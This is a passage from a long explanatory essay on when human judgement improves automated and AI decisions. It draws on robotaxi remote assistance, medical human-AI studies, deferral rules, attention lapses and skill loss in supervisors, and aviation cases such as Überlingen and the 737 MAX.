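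Hogan gives a deeper reason to expect that driverless cars will keep needing people. He regards driving as "a social behavior", in which people wave each other through, read faces and improvise an order when the lights fail. No set of rules could cover every such exchange. Yet he expects developers to solve the problems as they come up, much as new drivers do. His argument is better evidence that many problems remain than that they will never be solved. It also applies less to software that can reason about an unfamiliar scene than to software that needs a rule for it.

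Repeated faults don't prove that driverless cars will always have them. The cars may have failed in construction zones in October because the June update was poor, or because they met a different layout of cones. Machines are also getting better at reasoning about rare events like Meehl's broken leg, though these cases show that Waymo's cars could not yet do so reliably in November 2026.

Situational judgement also doesn't have to come from a remote assistant. In Austin the assistant gave the wrong answer, and in San Francisco there were too few assistants to answer in time. Other people limited the harm. Highway patrol officers blocked the car on Highway 280, California officials withdrew its permission to use freeways, and Waymo's managers took the fleet off the streets during the blackout. Even if driverless cars need human judgement for decades, much of it may come from people who can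 see the road or who have authority over the fleet.

Particular faults do disappear, and the cars probably need less help on familiar streets than they did. But Waymo has not yet shown that its software detects unfamiliar situations reliably enough to stop or request help when it should. California was right to treat that ability as a condition for freeway driving.

### Figures that would tell them apart

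The most useful figure would be how many times per million miles an agent's answer to a request changed what the car did. Companies would have to report it separately for each city and type of road, because a fleet that moves to easier streets will need less help even if its software stays the same.

The trend in the request rate would then matter more than its level. The table shows two invented fleets that both start with 100 such requests per million miles. In the first, the rate halves every year. In the second, 90 of the requests come from faults that halve every year, and the other ten come from situations that are new each time.

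| Years of driving | Faults only | Faults plus a lasting need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 25 | 33 |
| 3 | 13 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 |

After one year, the two fleets need almost the same amount of help, and an ordinary change in traffic could hide the difference. After five years, the second needs about four times as much help as the first. Both explanations predict that requests will fall, so Waymo's statement to Markey that its rate has fallen does not show which is correct.

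Companies could also sort requests for help and incidents into those that repeat a known problem and those that are new. Repeated problems, such as the same cones confusing the cars, are faults for engineers to fix. But if new problems keep appearing every month, at a rate that does not fall with experience, the need for human help is more likely to last. Companies could test this when they expand, because cars that have learned to cope with surprises in general should need less help in their first month in a tenth city than in their first month in the second.

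A short run without incidents does not show that a fault is gone. Waymo's cars had eleven closed-lane incidents over 40 days in the autumn. At that rate, if the incidents were independent, the chance of going 11 days without one would be only about 5%. But three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, so the incidents were not independent. If the eleven came from five separate occasions, a run without incidents would have to last 24 days to be equally unlikely. The autumn incidents in the recall papers begin on 1 October, 98 days after freeway trips resumed. If the cars entered no closed lanes in between, the problem remained through more than three months of clean driving.

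Markey's office has said he will introduce a bill setting standards for remote assistance, including where agents work, what qualifications they need, how much signal delay is allowed and what companies must report. The reporting rules would help most in showing whether driverless cars still need human judgement, provided they cover more than the cars' requests for help. A count of requests leaves out every car that drove into a closed lane without sending one. To find those cases, companies would have to search their driving logs for moments when a car should have sent a request but did not, and compare the results with reports from police and road crews.

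## Does adding a person to a good predictor improve the result?

The best evidence on whether a person improves a good predictor comes from controlled experiments, most of them in medicine, because the crash record of driverless cars cannot settle the question.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 estimates from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined score would be at about the 74th percentile of scores for people alone and the 41st percentile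 of scores for the better performer.

Combining people with AI beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

In one of the pooled studies, adding a person to the AI improved the result on one task and worsened it on another, although the interface was the same and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it.

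This meta-analysis is part of the case that Emanuel and his co-authors make for autonomous medical AI, according to epocrates. It supports their case where AI is already better than doctors. However, in more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output before making the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the AI beforehand. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to rule out a loss. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against the common arrangement in which a person decides after seeing the AI's output, but it provides little evidence about others.

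### Which cases to overrule

Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 1,000 cases and a person is right in 90%. If the person's answer replaces the AI's in 100 random cases, accuracy falls to 94.5%. If it instead replaces the AI's in 100 cases where the AI is right only 60% of the time and the person 85%, accuracy rises to 97.5%, even though the person is less accurate than the AI overall.

In practice, a person will find some of the hard cases and mistake some easy ones for hard. Outside the hard tenth of cases, the AI is right about 99% of the time and the person about 91%. The table shows the results when the person decides 100 cases in place of the AI.

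| Hard cases among the 100 | AI errors removed | Human errors added | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (chosen at random) | 5 | 10 | 94.5% |
| 25 | 11 | 11 | 95.0% |
| 50 | 21 | 12 | 95.8% |
| 100 | 40 | 15 | 97.5% |

To do as well as the predictor alone, the person has to find 25 hard cases, two and a half times as many as they would find by chance. The gain depends on knowing which cases to take over, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

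### Doctors who see the AI's answer

A recent experiment lets us measure that skill. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer multiple-choice questions, first alone. The physicians then saw an AI assistant's answer, along with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited, and could change their own.

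The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, calculated from the study's counts. The table, based on the same counts, shows where the doctors' final answers gained and lost accuracy.

| Doctor's final answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors, or 34%, and gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that the AI got right, or 10%. They did worse than the doctor in the earlier example of overriding a diagnosis, who caught half of the errors and made 5% of the right answers wrong. At these doctors' rates, a doctor's check would improve on the AI only if the AI were right less than about 76% of the time.

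The doctors could have done much better, scoring 94% if their final answer had been right whenever either they or the AI was right at first.

The citations, a common remedy for blind trust in AI, helped the doctors when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Doctors who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one in 77% of cases when a citation seemed to support it, and in 34% when none did. Doctors who started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when none did.

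The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model much weaker than today's best models. On a larger set of questions from the same collection, GPT-5 scored about 93%, which would leave doctors fewer errors to catch.

Doctors treating real patients don't have a list of answers to choose from. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. The 2026 version includes a randomised study in which 101 US physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They had conventional resources for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for the other two.

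The physicians wrote better plans with AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions the AI had made. If they had included those suggestions, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians and the AI as they had used it. Most of the physicians barely consulted the AI. In cases where they used it at all, they averaged 1.8 exchanges with it.

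The AI systems also made mistakes that a good colleague might catch. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. A doctor who only checks what is on the AI's list will miss most of these errors, because catching an omission requires thinking of what the AI left out.

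Other studies have found similar gaps:

- On real patient cases, GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians using it, as epocrates reports.
- UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study from February 2026 in which an AI did well alone, but people who used it made no better medical decisions and sometimes made worse ones.
- A randomised trial in rheumatology found that a language model certified in the EU saved doctors time on each case without making their diagnoses more accurate, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

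The strongest evidence that adding a person can improve the result comes from combining people's diagnoses with those of AI models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes.

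Suppose three diagnosticians answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Under a voting rule, nobody has to decide when to trust the AI. People supply some of the information and a formula combines it, an approach broadly in line with Meehl's findings.

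### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors combine an AI's prediction with their own. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and at other times they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

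The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Uncertain predictions should do no harm, because radiologists can give them little weight.

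Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. In the model that best fits their behaviour, the AI's evidence gets a weight of 0.26 and their own gets 0.88. The correct weight for each would be 1.

Second, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 30%. The AI also reports 30%, because of the same shadow. Its report adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 30%. Someone who counted the report as new evidence, at full weight, would raise the estimate to 62%. With the weights in the model, the radiologist ends up at about 40%. Underweighting the AI makes the error smaller here, but it also means radiologists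 make too little use of the AI's evidence when that evidence is new.

These mistakes change who should read each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best division of labour would give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. For cloudy patches in the lungs, a common finding, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases if missing the disease were costly enough. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI would decide nearly all cases.

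Newer software would probably shift the division. The experiment used an academic AI model that took only the image as input. A model that also used the clinical history might remove much of the radiologists' advantage.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial in this area, MASAI, varied how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts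 interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ASCO Post reports that false positives did not increase.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, about 82 cases against 93. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI support, and it did. It did not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline.

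Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. These rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But the women screened with AI support had only 11 fewer cancers found in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found in that time without AI. Finding a growing cancer early may save a life, but treating one that would never have caused trouble does harm, and these results don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

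MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It does not show what the remaining radiologist contributes, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. Other trials that add AI to human work have the same limitation, such as the 43 colonoscopy trials that Knowable Magazine mentions, in which doctors with AI found more polyps.

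### Letting the system choose the cases

In MASAI, the AI's score determined how much human attention each mammogram received. A deferral rule goes further by letting the system decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. *MIT Researchers Develop AI System That Defers to a Human Collaborator* (Curry, 2020) describes an early example that adjusted to the expert's skill and availability and performed 8% better than either the expert or the AI alone.

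Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, derive a simple form of the rule for true-or-false questions. Let *x* be a well-calibrated AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be how often people are right after they see *x*. The system should decide for itself whenever

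max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

For example, if the AI gives a 97% chance that a statement is true, and people who see that figure are right 90% of the time, the AI should decide. If it gives a 60% chance, and people who see that figure are right 72% of the time, the people should decide.

An online fact-checking experiment tested rules for dividing cases between AI and people. The best rule let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and passed the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, and the benefit came from choosing whether the AI or a person decided each case. This agrees with the radiology experiment.

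The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In August 2026, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best rule would still pass some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This supports the view that better prediction replaces the person, at least for questions whose answers somebody can look up. But the participants were not trained fact-checkers, and professionals might have more to add.

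A rule can also refer part of a case to an expert. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) treat human judgement as information that takes resources to obtain, and calculate which factors in a decision an expert should assess, given what the AI has already reported.

### A system that learns when to ask

A fixed rule goes out of date when the AI changes, and it learns nothing from the answers people give. CARE, a framework that Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, presented in October 2026, is meant to solve both problems. It handles yes-or-no decisions as follows:

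1. The AI gives a probability and a level of confidence.
2. CARE corrects both, using earlier cases in which the human answer differed from the AI's. Similar cases count for more, so a mistake about a pedestrian at one junction affects predictions at junctions like it.
3. CARE compares the corrected confidence with a threshold. If the confidence is high enough, the AI's corrected decision stands.
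4. Otherwise, a person decides. CARE then uses the answer to improve its corrections and reset the threshold.

The threshold depends on how often the system has been confidently wrong. In a simplified example, the target is that no more than 5% of final decisions are wrong, and people have already answered 1,000 cases, of which the corrected AI would have got 80 wrong. CARE sets the threshold so that the AI's confidence was above it in only 25 of those 80 mistakes, or 2.5% of all the cases. The other half of the 5% is a safety margin. The full method also adjusts for the reviewed cases being harder than average.

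Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on four tasks. In the driving task, CARE predicted whether a car in a simulated traffic scene would come within a second of a collision. With a 5% target, it sent 43.8% of the first 1,000 scenes to a person, and 25.6% of the last 1,000. Over the same period, the corrected AI's error rate without human help fell from 13.1% to 8.6%. A rule that set a threshold but never corrected the AI sent about half of the scenes to a person. Across all four tasks, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was tested against.

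The amount of help also depends on how strict the target is, as the results for the driving task show.

| Target for wrong decisions | Wrong decisions | Scenes passed to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 74.6% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 37.7% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 26.6% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 12.4% |

If the system were allowed to misjudge 1% of dangerous scenes, a person would still have to decide three-quarters of the scenes, and that error rate would be far too high for driving a car. The AI in this test was deliberately simple, so a better one would improve these figures.

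These experiments used reference answers in place of a person's judgement. For the driving task, the answers came from a more detailed simulation. CARE's guarantee assumes that human answers are always correct, but people make mistakes, as the agent who misread the school bus in Austin did. If people got 10% of the scenes they judged wrong, the overall error rate with the 5% target would rise from about 4.4% to 7%.

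The guarantee also assumes that the mix of cases stays the same. If a city changed how it marks closed lanes, that assumption would fail, and the system's predictions about the new markings might be wrong with high confidence until somebody noticed. Because the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all cases, a rare but deadly kind of scene could have a much higher error rate without pushing the average above the target.

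### What a right answer leaves out

Researchers need to know the right answer to score people and machines. The dermatology questions came with an answer key. For the X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most chest diseases have no definitive test. Such studies test prediction, and most of them barely test valuation.

Scoring the predictions still involves a value judgement about how bad each kind of error is. The CARE experiments count a missed collision and a false alarm as equally bad. The radiologists' recommendations for treatment or follow-up imply that they thought missing a disease was about twice as bad as a false alarm. A rule for deferring to a person that weights both errors equally could therefore leave the AI to decide cases that these radiologists would want to see.

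Wu and colleagues come closest to testing valuation. They had 29 physicians rate thousands of possible actions by how far the benefit outweighed the harm, then penalised severe errors more than mild ones. But the ratings reflect doctors' values, and two patients with the same cancer may reasonably disagree about whether a small chance of a cure is worth months of harsh treatment. A doctor who respects a patient's wish to avoid that treatment could lose marks for not recommending it.

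To study valuation, researchers would have to ask patients what they wanted and measure how well the decisions matched. They would also need a different kind of deferral rule. If an AI gives a 99% probability that a patient has cancer, a rule based on confidence would not pass the case to anyone, even though the patient hasn't said whether they want treatment.

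## Can people still step in when they are needed?

Passing hard cases to a person works only if that person is paying attention, understands the situation and still has the skill to deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can undermine all three. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where operators had begun to monitor machines they used to control by hand.

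Bainbridge wrote that designers often see operators as unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These are the hardest cases, and operators get little practice because the machine handles the easy ones.

Supervisors get less practice at stepping in as the system improves. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year gets 2,000 chances to practise if the system needs correcting once an hour, but only one chance every five years if it needs correcting once every 10,000 hours. That one chance may come in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

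She also noticed that the supervisors of her day had usually run their plants by hand first, so they relied on skills that later generations would never have learned. Someone who has only ever ridden in self-driving cars would likewise lack the skills to take the wheel on a wet road.

### Lapsing attention

Bainbridge cited experiments by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge inferred that it is "humanly impossible" to monitor a machine for unlikely faults, which is a stronger claim than Mackworth's figures support. But Mackworth's volunteers had something to report every two or three minutes on average, while the supervisor of a good automated system may wait for months.

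The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how badly attention can lapse. The car's operator had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her more slowly.

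Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. To avoid braking for false alarms, its engineers had designed the software not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to take over. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also begun sending out cars with one operator instead of two.

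The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also reviewed research from air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and concluded that people in general are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as failures become rarer.

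A supervisor who rarely sees errors may catch a smaller share of them, which can cancel out some of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors over a given distance and its supervisor catches 90, so ten get through. Engineers then cut the errors to ten, but the supervisor now catches only half, so five get through. The number of errors that get through has fallen by only half, even though the machine makes 90% fewer.

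### Supervised driving on public roads

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) require ordinary drivers to watch the road throughout, as Uber's operator was required to do. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes since 2016. One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using a driver-assistance system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three other deadly crashes from federal records and notes that redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

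A driving system that was switched on during a crash did not necessarily cause it. Drivers can also intervene when they should not. In July, the NTSB confirmed that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

*Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that senators have asked Tesla to support its claim that FSD is ten times safer than human drivers. Even if the figure is right, it describes a car and a driver working together, so it cannot show how often the driver prevented a crash or how the car would perform with an inattentive driver. To find out, researchers would need to know how often drivers intervened, how much time they had, and how often they should have intervened but did not.

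### Taking over after a warning

At Level 3, the driver may stop watching until the car asks them to take over. This spares them constant vigilance, but they then have to work out what is happening before they can respond usefully. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to act quickly can't do that, so they act on very little information.

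Drivers differ greatly in how long they take to take back control from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people rode in a simulated car at 70 mph (113 km/h) and were asked to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which the car would travel about 60 and 800 metres respectively. People respond faster when the request is urgent, so these times don't show how long a driver needs in an emergency. They do show that a warning long enough for the typical driver can be much too short for some.

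Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people video clips of a three-lane road, lasting from one to 20 seconds, and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People remembered the other cars' positions more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about seven to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes over after five seconds may therefore know that there is a car in the next lane but misjudge whether it is catching up.

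### Keeping a hand on the wheel

Another approach is to keep the driver involved in the steering throughout. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. Under traded control, the car steered until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough to take over completely. Under shared control, the driver and the car both applied force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel how the car was steering and correct it continuously.

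Researchers at Delft University of Technology had 24 drivers overtake a series of vehicles on a two-way road at 50 km/h in a simulator. In every automated run, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered into the rider's path without warning the driver. Drivers reacted faster and stayed further from a collision under shared control. The difference in reaction time was larger than the typical spread in reaction times.

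The drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were doing. George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control, which counts against complacency as the explanation. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. If so, asking drivers whether they feel in control is not a safe way to test a car.

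George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from around the university. They knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every run, each lasting less than two minutes. The experiment therefore tests how well drivers can correct a car when they expect trouble, but gives little evidence about how well they would do so after many uneventful journeys.

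### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after it was introduced. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), or by about 60 patients in every 1,000 (95% interval 16 to 105). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

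Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to use AI or not, and other things changed between the periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose by 74%. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but the study could not adjust for things nobody had recorded.

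In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below their earlier rate without it. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, or something else may have lowered detection whether or not they used the AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

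| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they had it. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did only a few examinations in the last phase.

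The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital that gives up AI would have less to worry about than one whose system fails for an afternoon. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Skill loss in medicine is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that attention lapses.

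### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation has long experience of deciding when people should overrule machines, and one of its firmest rules is that pilots should follow the instructions of their collision-avoidance system. The rule came after a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002.

A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying towards the same point at the same height. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, with his main telephone lines down and part of his warning system out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision.

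Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS. The two units exchange signals so that one gives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Seven seconds after the controller spoke, the Tupolev's unit gave the instruction to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend without knowing about the TCAS instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided, and all 71 people on board died.

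Either instruction would probably have worked if everyone had followed it. The danger came from two sources of authority with no clear rule about which came first. The German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global standards, has since made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

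TCAS deserves priority here because it has more current information than the controller, whose radar updates only every few seconds, and because it coordinates both aircraft at once. Nobody on either plane could want a collision, so there are also no competing aims to weigh. People still exercised authority in advance by writing the rule that gives TCAS priority.

### A machine that watches the pilot

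Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted its F-16 fighter jets with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and then gives control back to the pilot. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot over Arizona who had blacked out in a hard turn. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

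A warning would have been useless to an unconscious pilot. But engineers also designed the system to stay out of a conscious pilot's way. It waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it.

This arrangement reverses the one in Uber's test car. The person flies and the software monitors, which is a better division of work because software does not get bored. The arrangement is less attractive where the machine is much better at the whole task. If driverless taxis crash far less often than human drivers, putting people back at the wheel with software as a safety net would probably cause more deaths.

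### Flying with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on the idea and published the results in 2025. The researchers could not establish that this would be as safe with today's cockpits as having two pilots at the controls.

Concerns about leaving one pilot at the controls included the pilot falling ill or asleep unnoticed, and making mistakes that a second pilot would have caught. Another concern was sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. A resting pilot called back in an emergency has the same problem as a driver after a takeover request, but it is worse because the pilot may still be groggy.

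EASA's finding is consistent with the rule on TCAS. Avoiding a collision is a single decision with a fixed aim, while a crew may have to decide whether to divert for a sick passenger, which airport to choose in bad weather, or what to do about smoke that might come from a faulty oven. In those cases the aim of the flight can change, and the crew usually has minutes to discuss what to do. The finding could change if cockpits had better ways of detecting an incapacitated pilot or checking the remaining one.

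### Who gets priority

These cases suggest that designers and regulators tend to give machines priority when the goal is fixed and time is short, and to leave people in charge when the goal may change and there is time to think.

| Decision | Time available | Could the goal change? | Who has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the ground in a fighter jet | A second or two | Rarely | Machine, unless the pilot overrides it |
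| Avoiding another airliner | Under a minute | Hardly ever | TCAS, over the controller |
| Choosing where to divert | Usually minutes | Yes | Crew |
| Taking a robotaxi fleet off the road | Minutes to hours | Yes | Managers and officials |

Bainbridge had similarly concluded that if a plant can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

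### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX seems to be an exception to this pattern. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, which can lead to a stall. The goal was fixed and time could be short, so by the reasoning above the software should have had priority. But it contributed to two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people.

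MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. MCAS had a sensible purpose, but it failed at perception, the part of the task that machines are supposed to do especially well.

Pilots formally had the last word already, so the crashes do not show that they should always have it. They could stop MCAS by switching off the motor that moved the tail surface, and the crew of the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight did so and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and had assumed in its safety analysis that a crew would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. Investigators for a US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond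 in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

Boeing had therefore made two mistakes. It let software push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and it relied on pilots to correct the software faster than they could. The revised software compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each event, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back. A fixed goal and a short deadline are good reasons to automate a decision, but the automated system also needs information that a single fault cannot corrupt and a limit on the harm it can do when it is wrong.

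### What might help

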